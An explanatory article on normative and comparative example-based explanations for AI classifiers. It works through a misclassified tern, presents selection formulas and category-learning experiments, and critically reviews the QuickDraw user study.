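# Normative and Comparative Examples: Showing AI Users Cases from the Same Class or from Competing Classes

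## What are normative and comparative examples?

Normative and comparative examples are two kinds of past case that an interface can show beside an AI system's answer to help a person understand or check it. Normative examples all come from one class and show what its members look like. Comparative examples, also called contrasting examples, come from one or more other classes that the new case resembles and show what someone might confuse it with. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) proposed both kinds for QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network guesses what people are drawing.

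Normative and comparative examples both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The idea is much older than the field. Lawyers in common-law countries argue both from precedents with similar outcomes and from precedents with similar facts but different outcomes, as Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) point out in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*.

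### How a classifier finds similar pictures

A classifier is a program that assigns a case, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from a training set, a collection of cases already labeled with their classes. CUB-200, a widely used training set, contains 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species, about 30 per species. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses several classifiers for these birds. The best of them named the right species for 85.83% of photographs outside the training set.

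For each photograph, such a classifier computes 200 probabilities, one per species, which add up to 1. The species with the highest probability is the predicted class, which the interface presents as the AI's answer. Competing classes are lower-ranked species that still have relatively high probabilities or look plausible to the user.

On the way from pixels to probabilities, the network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, its representation. The network that Nguyen and colleagues used, a common design called ResNet-50, describes a photograph by 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions on a seven-by-seven grid. Averaging over the positions leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers. If $g(x)$ stands for the representation of picture $x$, and $g_j(x)$ for its $j$-th number, then the distance between two pictures is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended to $m$ dimensions:

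$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(g_j(x) - g_j(x')\big)^2}$$

The nearest neighbour of a new photograph is the training picture whose representation is closest to the photograph's. The system computes and stores the representation of every training picture once. For each new photograph, it computes a representation, measures the distance to each stored one and sorts the training pictures by distance.

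Examples that are near each other in this sense may not look alike to people. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) asked people to tell butterflies from moths using one neighbour from each class. When an ordinary classifier with 97.5% accuracy supplied the neighbours, people got 60.5% right, while others who saw randomly chosen examples got 77.5%. When the researchers also trained the network on human judgements of which pictures look alike, people got 95.3% right. Microsoft's design guidance on showing examples lists similarity criteria that mean nothing to users as a common pitfall.

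### One tern, two sets of pictures

A talk on *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, uses a photograph of an Elegant Tern, a seabird. The classifier assigns 64% to Caspian Tern, 31% to Elegant Tern, 2% to Least Tern, 1% to Forster's Tern and 1% to Arctic Tern. (Rounding and the other 195 species account for the missing 1%.) It therefore wrongly predicts Caspian Tern and ranks the correct class second.

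Suppose the interface has room for five pictures. It can show five from the predicted class or one from each of the five most probable classes.

| Selection | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class only | Caspian Tern | Caspian Tern | Caspian Tern | Caspian Tern | Caspian Tern |
| Five most probable classes | Caspian Tern | Elegant Tern | Least Tern | Forster's Tern | Arctic Tern |

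The user reads above the pictures that a robot named Sam guessed Caspian Tern with 64% confidence, and is then asked, "Is this bird a Caspian Tern?" In this accept/reject task, the user has to say whether the AI's label is right. Five Caspian Terns all look much like the bird in the photograph, and a layperson can't tell from the screen that another, very similar species exists, whereas the mixed set includes that species.

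The first picture in the mixed set comes from the predicted class, so the set is not purely comparative. Comparing the two displays, as Nguyen and colleagues did in an experiment, changes two things at once. With the mixed set, the user sees four contrasting birds but only one Caspian Tern instead of five, and so gets less sense of how much Caspian Terns vary.

### The selection rules

Let $D$ be the training set, $D_y$ the training pictures with label $y$, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of all classes, and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class of the new case $x$. Let $\mathrm{NN}_k(x, S)$ be the $k$ pictures in the set $S$ closest to $x$.

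The *predicted-class rule* takes the $k$ nearest neighbours within the predicted class:

$$E_{\text{pred}}(x) = \mathrm{NN}_k(x, D_{\hat{y}})$$

With $k = 5$, it yields the five Caspian Terns. Liu and colleagues use it with $k = 1$ and call it justification, because the example supports a label the system has already given.

The *every-class rule* takes the nearest neighbour in each class:

$$E_{\text{all}}(x) = \{\mathrm{NN}_1(x, D_y) : y \in \mathcal{Y}\}$$

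Liu and colleagues call this neutral decision support, and they also hide the predicted label so that people decide for themselves. The rule suits a question with two possible answers, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. It is less practical for CUB-200, which has 200 classes of birds, because the screen would have to show a bird from each one.

The *probable-class rule* avoids that by keeping only the $K$ classes with the highest probabilities, here written $T_K(x)$:

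$$E_{\text{prob}}(x) = \{\mathrm{NN}_1(x, D_c) : c \in T_K(x)\}$$

Nguyen and colleagues call the result probable-class nearest neighbours (PCNN). They set $K$ to 5 for human users, to keep the display readable, and to 10 for an automatic procedure that uses the pictures to correct the classifier's ranking. If $K$ is 1, the rule returns only the nearest member of the predicted class. If $K$ equals the number of classes, it returns the same pictures as the every-class rule.

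A short list can omit the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that their best unaided bird classifier ranked the right species first for 85.86% of photographs and among the first five for 97.48%. A five-picture display would therefore include the right species in about 82% of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. In the other 18% or so, all five pictures show the wrong species, and a user who picks the best match will still be mistaken.

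A system that shows normative examples must also choose which members of the class to show, because those nearest to the user's case may not be the most typical. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, developed a method for selecting typical examples and tested it on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. The method makes a prototype of the predicted class by taking the median value of each pixel across the class's training pictures. It then picks the three pictures that differ least from the prototype in the regions that matter most for recognising the class. The selected pictures were farther from the user's case than ordinary nearest neighbours were (an average distance of 6.87 against 4.92) but closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

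The difference matters most when the label is wrong. The five nearest Caspian Terns are the ones in the training set that most resemble this Elegant Tern in the network's representation, so they may well be unusual Caspian Terns. Typical ones would make the mismatch easier to see, which is the effect Ford and Keane wanted.

Comparative examples are real cases with their own labels, whereas a counterfactual is a version of the user's case, altered until the model gives it a different label. If a bank's model refuses an applicant a two-year loan of 5,000 dollars, another applicant's successful request would be a comparative example. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a counterfactual with the statement that the refused applicant would have got 4,500 dollars over one year.

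Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey, uses "counterfactual" for the closest real samples that the model labels differently. Delaney and colleagues call such real cases "nearest unlike neighbours", but they too describe QuickDraw's comparative drawings as counterfactuals. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, divides examples in another way, defining similar examples only by their features and typical examples only by their label.

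### Predicted class or intended class?

The definition of normative examples refers to "one class" but doesn't specify which. In the tern case it was the predicted class, and in QuickDraw it was the class the player had in mind.

In the game, a player draws an assigned object, such as an avocado, and the network tries to identify it. After a failed round, Google's result screen shows the player the assigned object and then what the network rated as closer to the drawing. The normative examples for an avocado were other people's drawings of avocados, which Microsoft's *Image recognition* page describes as drawings that "taught the system what an avocado looks like". The comparative examples were drawings of similar things, such as pears and potatoes, according to Delaney and colleagues.

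Now suppose the network mistook the avocado for a pear. In QuickDraw's terms, the avocados, which belong to the intended class, are normative, and the pears, which belong to the predicted class, are comparative. Under the predicted-class rule from the bird work, the pears would be normative and the avocados would be a contrast.

If $y^*$ is the intended class, or more generally the true one, then the examples under the two readings of "normative" are $\mathrm{NN}_k(x, D_{\hat{y}})$ and $\mathrm{NN}_k(x, D_{y^*})$. These sets are identical when the AI is right, because $\hat{y} = y^*$, and share no pictures when it is wrong, because each training picture has only one label. For the misread tern, the intended-class examples would be five pictures of Elegant Terns.

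The two selections also have different effects after a mistake. Intended-class examples, such as avocados, let the player see how the drawing differs from what the network learned to call an avocado. Predicted-class examples, such as five Caspian Terns, lend support to a wrong answer. A system can always find predicted-class examples, but intended-class examples require somebody to know the correct class already. The player of a drawing game knows it, as does a teacher who sets an exercise, but a birdwatcher who consults an app about an unfamiliar bird does not. Results from QuickDraw therefore provide little evidence about how predicted-class examples would affect the birdwatcher.

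Later writers have not cleared this up. Prajescu and Confalonieri define normative explanations as examples from "the same category as the given case", but if the system has miscategorised the case, this could mean either the predicted category or the intended one. The terms "predicted-class examples" and "intended-class examples" distinguish the two.

### What the studies measure

Claims that one kind of example "works better" can refer to several outcomes. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that comparative examples reveal an AI's limitations more effectively than normative ones. That could mean that users rate the AI as less competent, that they can predict where it will fail, or that they reject more of its wrong answers, and each of these claims would need its own evidence.

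Perceived capability is how competent users say the AI is. It can change while the AI's accuracy stays the same. Felt understanding is how well users say they understand the system. The QuickDraw study measured both.

Tested understanding requires a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting what the system will do with a new case. It can differ from felt understanding. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin, in which neither example-based nor counterfactual explanations helped participants predict outcomes better than no explanation did. They warn that explanations may make people more satisfied with a system without giving them any insight into how it works.

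Acceptance is a matter of behaviour, and it needs two numbers. Let $a_R$ be the share of the AI's right labels that a person accepts and $a_W$ the share of its wrong labels that the person accepts. Over-reliance, accepting a wrong label, has the rate $a_W$. Under-reliance, rejecting a right one, has the rate $1 - a_R$. If a fraction $p$ of the labels in a test are right, the person's accuracy is

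$$p\,a_R + (1 - p)(1 - a_W)$$

Someone who accepts everything scores $p$ without using any judgement. That is 50% on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong labels, and about 86% on the bird classifier's ordinary output. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of their general readiness to accept. It depends on how far $a_R$ is above $a_W$. A display that lowers both rates together has mostly made people more doubtful.

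Many experiments do not report enough to show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance, so at least five measured over-reliance without measuring under-reliance. They also conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI at the right moments.

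The task design also limits what we can learn from a user's acceptance. In 20 of those 22 studies, people gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. An accept/reject task doesn't collect a first answer, so it doesn't show whether a user who correctly accepts "Caspian Tern" compared the pictures carefully or already knew the bird.

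## Why would the choice of class change what a person learns?

Psychologists compared the effects of same-class and different-class examples decades before anyone showed them alongside an AI's answer. In a typical experiment, people study labelled members of unfamiliar classes, such as painters' styles or invented creatures, and then try to classify new members. How the researcher orders or pairs the examples affects which comparisons people make.

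Comparing members of one class can show a person which features they share and how much they vary, while comparing members of different classes can show which features distinguish the classes. These are often different features. For example, all crocodiles have scales, but scales don't distinguish them from alligators, which also have them.

### A worked example with two insects

Suppose a learner wants to tell two species of insect apart and has four labelled specimens.

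| Insect | Species | Body | Wings | Antennae |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | green | spotted | clubbed |
| 2 | A | green | plain | clubbed |
| 3 | B | green | spotted | straight |
| 4 | B | green | plain | straight |

Body colour is the same in both species, wing pattern varies within each, and only the antennae separate them. The learner knows that exactly one feature separates the species, but not which one.

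Insects 1 and 2 both belong to species A but have different wings, so wing pattern can't be what distinguishes A from species B. The difference could still be colour or antennae, and more specimens of species A would never show which, because all of them are green with clubbed antennae. The learner now has a good idea of what species A looks like, including how much its wings vary, but still can't say how it differs from species B.

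Insects 1 and 3 belong to different species and differ only in their antennae, so comparing them is enough to show that antennae distinguish the species. Insects 1 and 4 also belong to different species, but they differ in both wings and antennae, so comparing them rules out only colour. The learner would also need to compare insects 1 and 2 to reach the answer.

In symbols, let $s$ be the separating feature and $\Delta(x, x')$ the set of features in which insects $x$ and $x'$ differ. Then

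$$s \notin \Delta(x, x') \text{ if the species are the same}, \qquad s \in \Delta(x, x') \text{ if they are different.}$$

A learner can rule out any feature that differs between two insects of the same class and any feature that two insects of different classes share.

A learner who doesn't know how many features matter learns less from a different-class pair, because the pair shows only that at least one of the differences matters. Most such pairs differ in several features. If insects have five yes/no features and one of them separates two species, there are 32 possible insects, 16 in each species, and 256 pairs with one insect from each. Only 16 of those pairs differ in the separating feature alone. By contrast, all 240 same-species pairs let the learner rule out at least one feature, provided that members of a species always agree on the features that define it.

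*Comparison processes in category learning* (2008) reached a similar conclusion from a theoretical analysis: in most everyday situations, comparing members of the same class is far more informative than comparing members of different classes. This applies to typical pairs, so it does not necessarily favour normative examples when the comparative ones are chosen for their similarity. A system that picks the nearest neighbours from a competing class should produce pairs more like insects 1 and 3 than insects 1 and 4, if its measure of similarity matches people's, which Liu and colleagues found it may not.

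People also seem to find same-class pairs easier to use. Hammer, Hertz and colleagues (2007), in *Classification with positive and negative equivalence constraints*, gave people only same-class pairs or only different-class pairs, chosen to contain the same amount of information. People used the same-class pairs intuitively and quite efficiently, and the two kinds of pair differed greatly in usability.

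*The development of category learning strategies* (2009) reports a similar experiment with children and adults, in which two features of each object determined its class and two were irrelevant. Children aged 6 to 9½ learned from same-class pairs as well as older children and adults did. The young children failed to learn the classes from different-class pairs, while the older children and adults succeeded. Learning from different-class pairs therefore seems to require a strategy that people acquire later.

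### Mixing the classes or grouping them

Most experiments on this question vary the order in which people see single examples. In grouped study, people see members of one class in a row, which makes same-class comparison easy. In mixed study, the classes alternate, so neighbouring examples usually come from different classes.

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, asked students to learn the styles of 12 painters of landscapes and skyscapes. The researchers expected students to learn better from seeing each artist's paintings in a row, because this should make the common style easier to notice. In the first experiment, 120 students saw six paintings by each artist, for three seconds each, with the artist's name underneath. For half of the artists, the six paintings came one after another, and for the other half they were mixed with other artists' work. The students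 then tried to name the artists of paintings they hadn't seen before.

Mixing the artists' paintings worked much better than grouping them by artist. In the first round of the test, before feedback on their answers could teach them much, students answered correctly for 61% of the paintings by artists whose work they had studied mixed and 35% of those by artists whose work they had studied grouped. Kornell and Bjork then gave 72 other students either all mixed or all grouped paintings, and the scores were 59% for mixed and 36% for grouped.

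Mixing might only have helped students remember the artists' names, so Kornell and Bjork ran another experiment that didn't require names. Eighty students judged whether each new painting was by any of the artists they had studied. Half of the new paintings were by other artists with similar styles. Students correctly recognised 77% of the new paintings by artists they had studied mixed and 67% of those by artists they had studied grouped. They wrongly accepted about the same proportion of the other artists' paintings in both cases, so mixing had made them better at telling the studied artists' work from similar work, not just readier to say yes.

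The students misjudged which method had helped them. In the first experiment, 78% did better with mixed study, yet 78% said afterwards that grouping had been at least as good. In the recognition experiment, 64 of the 72 students who thought one method had worked better chose grouping. Kornell and Bjork suggest that a run of similar paintings feels easy to take in and that people mistake this ease for learning. The students gave these opinions after taking the test, but many could not use it to correct themselves. Kornell and Bjork asked 28 of the students how they had studied each artist. These students were right for 74% of the mixed artists but only 55% of the grouped ones, which was not reliably better than guessing.

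Mixing also leaves more time between two paintings by the same artist, and such spacing is known to help memory. *Putting category learning in order* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2013) describes an experiment by Kang and Pashler that separated the effect of spacing from the effect of mixing artists. Mixing the artists improved learning, but grouping the paintings by artist with an unrelated task after each one worked no better than ordinary grouping. Showing all of an artist's paintings at once, which is close to what an interface does when it displays five pictures from the predicted class, didn't help either.

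### When grouping works better

Kornell and Bjork also designed a task in which grouping examples worked better than mixing them. Students had to find one word that completed six phrases, such as "fire" for "___ cracker", "___ truck" and "___ ant". They later remembered 34% of the words when the six phrases had appeared together and 22% when they had been mixed with others. The phrases have little in common on the surface, so a person has to consider several together to find the link.

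Carvalho and Goldstone tested whether the same is true of pictures. They invented classes of blob-shaped "alien cells", with each class defined by one distinctive stretch of outline. In the high-similarity set, all the cells looked much alike, even across classes. In the low-similarity set, cells in the same class shared only the defining stretch, and cells from different classes differed in every feature.

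Each of 76 students learned three classes mostly mixed and three mostly grouped, with the class changing on 75% or 25% of trials. They guessed the class of each cell and then saw the right answer. On a later test with new cells, students did better on the high-similarity classes after mixed study and on the low-similarity classes after grouped study. The difference between the two sets was moderately large ($d = 0.76$, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation). The high-similarity classes were so hard that Carvalho and Goldstone excluded 15 of the 44 students who tried them, for scoring no better than chance during practice. The advantage of mixing therefore comes from students who learned something about these classes during practice.

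Practice scores were misleading here too. Students were more accurate during grouped practice with both sets, including the high-similarity classes they later classified worse. One reason may be that anyone who repeated the last correct answer would be right 75% of the time in grouped practice.

Carvalho and Goldstone attribute the results to attention. People look for differences between successive items from different classes, which helps when the classes are so similar that their differences are hard to find. They look for similarities between successive items from the same class, which helps when its members are so varied that what they share is hard to find. A related paper of theirs, *The sequence of study changes what is encoded during category learning*, found that after grouped study people were sensitive to features that were common in a class but did not distinguish it from others.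 After mixed study they did not seem to be. In the insect example, grouped study would teach people that species A is green.

Their second experiment was more like an AI interface because the previous cell stayed on the screen with its correct label while students classified the next one. Mixing had a slightly larger advantage than before with the high-similarity classes, but the advantage of grouping disappeared with the low-similarity classes. A third experiment used only low-similarity classes and showed students the labels instead of making them guess. Grouping was better overall, but students who studied mixed cells did somewhat better seeing two at a time than one. Carvalho and Goldstone suspect that placing items side by side makes differences stand out, which helps when a person needs to find them.

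### Asking people to explain

An AI user who wonders why a bird is a Caspian Tern is probably also wondering why it isn't something else. *Explanation recruits comparison in a category-learning task* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested whether trying to explain a label leads people to compare examples. Participants saw eight cartoon robots, four labelled "Glorp" and four labelled "Drent". Body shape was an obvious clue to the class but failed for two of the robots. The feet were a subtler clue that worked for all eight. Their shape differed from robot to robot, but every Glorp's feet had pointed bottoms and every Drent's had flat ones. The relative length of the two antennae also worked every time.

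The first experiment had 157 people in four groups. One group explained why each robot belonged to its class, one listed the similarities and differences between pairs of robots from the same class, one did both and one did neither. Those who only explained reported doing more comparing (5.51 out of 7) than those told to compare (4.47). People told to explain were also more likely to find a rule that worked for every robot, while being told to compare pairs made people less likely to find one. Only 8 of the 39 people who just compared pairs found such a rule.

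Edwards and colleagues wondered whether the poor result came from having people compare robots of the same class, but in a follow-up experiment, people who compared robots from different classes (a Glorp with a Drent) did no better. This counts against any simple claim that contrast helps. However, it is weak evidence about which examples to display, because all eight labelled robots stayed on the screen throughout and people could compare any of them.

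The number of robots people compared seemed to matter more. Two Glorps have feet of different shapes, so a person who compares only those two may decide that feet are irrelevant. Someone who looks at all four is more likely to notice that the feet are all pointed. In a second experiment, with 497 people, those told to compare all the members of a class found a fully reliable rule more often than those who compared pairs. A third experiment, with 284 people, showed a difference in the same direction, but it could easily have been due to chance. In that experiment, people who had to explain also reported comparing whole classes more, as before, and this accounted for part of their advantage. These findings about explaining rely on people's own reports of what they did. Zheng and Gentner (2026) likewise propose that explaining leads people to broad patterns by making them compare instances.

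### What this predicts for people who use AI

If AI users learn from examples in the same way, comparative examples should help them most when the predicted class and its competitors look alike. Caspian Terns and Elegant Terns both have a black cap and a pale grey back, but a labelled example of each would make it easier to notice that the Elegant Tern's bill is thinner.

Contrast should help less when a class is varied and its competitors are plainly different. Players of a drawing game, for example, may draw an avocado whole or cut in half. To learn what the network recognizes as an avocado, a player probably needs to see several such drawings. Carvalho and Goldstone raised or lowered similarity within and between classes together, so their results don't settle which kind of example to show when classes look alike but each varies widely, as harmless and cancerous moles do.

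The robot experiments suggest that one example per class may be too few, because some features show up only across several members. Two or three pictures from each of the two most likely classes, instead of one from each of five, would give the user a sense of how much each class varies and how the two differ. However, the evidence for comparing whole groups is mixed.

Users may also prefer the display they learn less from. Five pictures of the same species are easy to take in, as is a run of paintings by one artist. If users judge displays the way Kornell and Bjork's students judged study methods, they will say normative examples helped them understand even when comparative ones would have raised their scores. Users' ratings of how well they understand are therefore a poor way to choose between the two kinds of examples.

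### How learners differ from AI users

The students in these experiments were learning classes for later use. Kornell and Bjork's students saw 72 labelled paintings before the test, and Carvalho and Goldstone's classified 288 cells under each schedule in the first experiment. They then had to work from memory. An AI user typically judges one case while a handful of examples are still on the screen, and may never meet that class again. Mixing classes may help partly by improving what people remember, which matters little to someone who can look at the examples again.

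How people use the examples also matters. *Comparison-based learning of relational categories* (Patterson and Kurtz, 2020) found that people learned more from both same-class and different-class pairs when they studied them with the labels showing than when they had to guess the labels and were then corrected. An AI user does a bit of both, since the examples are labeled but the user still has to judge the case, usually without finding out the right answer.

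Kornell and Bjork's recognition test is the closest of these tasks to an accept/reject task, because students said yes or no to one new painting at a time. Mixing helped them accept more of the right paintings but did not help them reject look-alikes by artists they had never studied. An AI user faces a similar problem when the correct species is missing from the display.

Finally, nobody suggested an answer to the students during these tests, whereas the AI user sees one from the start. If Carvalho and Goldstone are right about attention, a user who reads "Caspian Tern" above five Caspian Terns will tend to look for similarities between those birds and the one in the photograph, even though the user needs to look for differences when the label is wrong.

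## What happened when QuickDraw users were shown each kind?

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook built normative and comparative examples into QuickDraw and studied their effects on 1,150 users. Unlike the learning experiments, this study involved an AI, and users saw the examples just after it had recognised, or failed to recognise, something they had drawn. The five-page paper won best short paper at the 2019 conference on Intelligent User Interfaces, according to Cai's publication list.

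### How the game works

Players sketch an assigned word, such as "tent", as fast as possible. The neural network guesses the word from the unfinished sketch, and the game reads its guesses aloud. In Quartz's *Google took your drawings and taught its AI to sketch*, a reporter compared this to Pictionary. If the network guesses correctly, the game announces the match. Otherwise the player hears "Sorry, I couldn't guess it."

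In one recorded round of six drawings, the network recognised the stairs, the doughnut, the tent and the tree. Its guesses for the tree began with "line", "nose" and "socks" and later included "the Eiffel Tower" and "peanut". For one of the two drawings it failed to recognise, its guesses included "string bean", "water slide", "pencil", "magic wand", "marker", "paintbrush" and "asparagus". When QuickDraw fails, it makes a series of guesses that never includes the right word, whereas the bird classifier gives a single wrong label. The QuickDraw player has therefore usually heard several competing classes before any examples appear.

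The network can choose only among a few hundred objects. It will never guess "fox", because its training included no foxes. More than 15 million players have contributed the training drawings. Google has released 50 million of these, including over 100,000 of bicycles, with a record of whether the network recognised each one. *QuickDrawer*, a web page that displays random samples of them, highlights the failures in red and describes the network as guessing correctly most of the time.

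Each of these drawings is labelled with the word that the game assigned, so an "avocado" may be drawn poorly, and the network may not have recognised it. Normative examples from such a collection show how people draw avocados, but not necessarily which drawings of avocados the network can recognise.

### What each group saw

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, describes the experiment as having three conditions, with each participant seeing only one. It also lists the study among those that compared explanations with no explanation, so the third group presumably saw no examples. It gives the number of participants as 1,070, not 1,150. The experimenters may have excluded the other 80 from their analysis. Either figure is about three times the average for studies of this design in the review.

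The system picked the examples automatically from the network's training drawings, such as other avocados for the normative group and pears or potatoes for the comparative group.

One reason to think that the normative examples came from the intended class, not the predicted class, is the avocado display that Microsoft reproduces under the heading "How a neural net system recognizes an avocado from a drawing". This isn't conclusive, because the two classes would be the same if the network guessed "avocado" correctly, as it may have.

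The other reason is that the comparison only works if the two groups saw different things after a failure. Every class the network has guessed by then is wrong, so examples from a predicted class would be pears or potatoes, which is what the comparative group saw. The normative examples therefore almost certainly came from the class of the assigned word.

If so, the normative display relied on the assigned word, which the network didn't have when it guessed. The comparative examples come closer to explaining what the network did, because they show what it might have confused the drawing with.

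### What the players reported

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire, which used a seven-point scale. They measured how well people felt they understood the AI by asking how much they agreed with a statement beginning "I understand how the AI". Rong and colleagues classify perceived capability as one of several beliefs that make up trust in a system.

When the network had failed, players who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook write that comparative examples "did not always improve perceptions of the algorithm".

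Players rated the network as more capable when it succeeded than when it failed, but this is an effect of the outcome, not of the examples. In summarising their findings, the researchers mention a benefit from normative examples only after failures. A player whose avocado the network has just recognised may have few questions left, and already has a reason to think well of the system. Rong and colleagues cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues in which a model's accuracy could affect trust more than how faithfully an explanation described the model.

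Comparative examples "did not always improve" users' opinions, but they may have done so on some questions. Rong and colleagues record in a table of findings that different explanations had positive effects on different beliefs about trust, which suggests that comparative examples raised at least one of them. The researchers' summary does not indicate that comparative examples made opinions worse than no examples did.

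Nor does the contrast between the two results establish that normative examples beat comparative ones. A study can find a significant rise in one group and none in another even when the two groups barely differ. How easily this happens depends on the size of the groups. If $n$ people in each of two groups give ratings with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the smallest true difference that a study would detect about four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

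$$\delta \approx 2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If the 1,070 people were split evenly into groups of about 357, and $\sigma$ was 1.5 points, a plausible spread for a seven-point scale, then $\delta$ is about 0.3 points. If only a third of the ratings followed a failure, $n$ falls to 119 and $\delta$ rises to more than 0.5. At that size, a rise of 0.5 points over the group without examples would be significant and a rise of 0.3 would not, even though the 0.2-point difference between the two rises could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that normative examples improved opinions after failures than it does for any ranking of the two kinds.

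### Why comparative examples might do less for the AI's reputation

The researchers suggest that comparative examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and may have surprised people. They offer this as a possible reason but did not measure it.

Comparative examples could raise one player's opinion of the network and lower another's, which would leave the average about where it was. A player who draws a tree and then sees a set of peanuts learns that the network relies on rough outlines and doesn't take into account that trees are large and grow in the ground. But a player whose avocado looks like the pears on the screen might find the mistake reasonable and think better of the network.

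Other studies have found that people think less of a system when an explanation exposes a fault. In research on the fairness of AI decisions by Dodge and colleagues, which Rong and colleagues also review, people gave their lowest fairness ratings to explanations based on similar cases, and to one other type, when these revealed a bias in the model. Springer and Whittaker ran two studies of how people react to a system that reveals its workings. Their abstract, in the same proceedings as the QuickDraw paper (ACM's *IUI '19- Proceedings of the 24th International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces*, 2019), reports that users expected a more transparent system to perform better but changed their minds after using it. Users' comments suggested that the extra information was distracting and undermined the simple rules of thumb they had formed about how the system worked. Springer and Whittaker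 concluded that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors.

Normative examples might also have improved opinions by shifting the blame from the network to the drawing. A player who saw twenty tidy avocados beside their own lopsided one could conclude that the drawing was at fault, while a player who saw only pears would have less reason to. The researchers did not propose this explanation, but it fits their result as well as theirs does. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask players after each failure whether the drawing or the network was responsible, and have other people judge how closely each drawing resembled the comparative examples. If opinions depend on whether the examples expose the network's limits, they should fall mainly when the resemblance is poor. If they depend on blame, normative examples should help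 most when players think they drew badly.

### Were the higher opinions justified?

Players in every group used the same network. If they were randomly assigned to see different examples, then a difference between groups in how capable they thought the network was came from the examples, not from its accuracy. Whether normative examples made players' opinions more accurate depends on what they would have thought without them.

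Suppose the network recognises seven drawings in ten. A player who has just watched it fail might expect it to recognise only five of the next ten, and examples that raise this estimate to six make it more accurate. But if the player already expects eight, examples that raise the estimate to nine make it less accurate. A rating of capability on a seven-point scale cannot distinguish these cases because it has no correct value, but asking players how many of the next ten drawings the network will recognise could. Since the network gets most drawings right, players may well underrate it just after a failure, and some of the rise in their opinion may have been deserved.

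However, normative examples are weak evidence of the network's capability. The game chooses them from drawings labelled "avocado", so it could show very similar ones even if the network trained on those drawings were almost useless. Comparative examples are more informative if they depend on what the network confuses with the player's drawing, because a bad network will tend to make stranger confusions. A player who thinks less of the network after seeing an avocado mistaken for a bicycle is responding to real evidence. Rong and colleagues argue more generally that good explanations also reveal a model's weaknesses, and that their purpose should be to help people trust the model when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong.

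The result for understanding has a similar weakness. Rong and colleagues' review, which sorts studies by what they measured, lists the QuickDraw study under trust and felt understanding but not under tested understanding. The two kinds of understanding often differ. In a study by Chromik and colleagues, people rated their own understanding of an AI system lower once they had to apply it. Cheng and colleagues found that showing people an algorithm's inner workings improved their test performance without significantly changing how well they thought they understood the algorithm.

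The players may also have mistaken ease for understanding, as Kornell and Bjork suspected of their students. The QuickDraw study can't show whether this happened, because it had no test scores to compare with the ratings.

The game would have allowed such a test. After seeing the examples, players could have drawn the same object again for the network to recognise. Normative examples should help with this if they teach people what the network classifies as an avocado. A second test could show players somebody else's drawing and ask them what the network would guess. Comparative examples might help more with this second test, because they show which classes lie close together. A display could do well on one test and poorly on the other, and researchers could not infer either result from how well players said they understood.

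Finally, players did not have to decide whether to believe the AI. They knew what they had tried to draw, so a guess of "pear" could not mislead someone who had drawn an avocado. They could not over-rely or under-rely on the network, and their opinions of it did not affect any decision.

People may respond differently to explanations when they have a decision to make. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, also covered by Rong and colleagues, people trusted example-based explanations more than rule-based ones in an artificial task where they had to work out how the AI behaved. The preference reversed when they used the AI to help them make decisions. QuickDraw is a real product, but its players' situation was closer to the artificial task than to decision-making. People with a high opinion of the network's capability might accept its labels more readily elsewhere, but the QuickDraw study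 provides no evidence on this.

### Choosing by the goal

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook concluded that each kind has advantages and disadvantages "depending on the goal", and they did not recommend one over the other. They also concluded that examples can be used to explain how an algorithm behaves.

Game designers can reasonably want players to keep drawing after a failure, and a display that leaves players feeling they understand the network may help. Someone testing the network before release would want to know which classes it confuses, so the pears would be more useful to them. If the tester then thought less of the network, that could be a sign that the display had worked.

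Researchers on the fairness of AI decisions have met the same problem. According to Rong and colleagues, several studies count an explanation as a success if it raises perceived fairness, while Dodge and colleagues count it as a success if it lowers perceived fairness. Both can be right, since an explanation should reassure people when the model is fair but not when it is biased. Similarly, we can't tell from the QuickDraw ratings which display is better without first deciding what players ought to think of the network.

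### How later writers describe the study

Later accounts tend to omit the conditions attached to the findings. Rong and colleagues describe most of the design accurately, but one of their tables lists both normative and comparative examples as improving users' sense that they understand the system. In the original study's summary, the researchers report that improvement only for normative examples, and only after failures. They write that comparative examples did not always improve users' perceptions.

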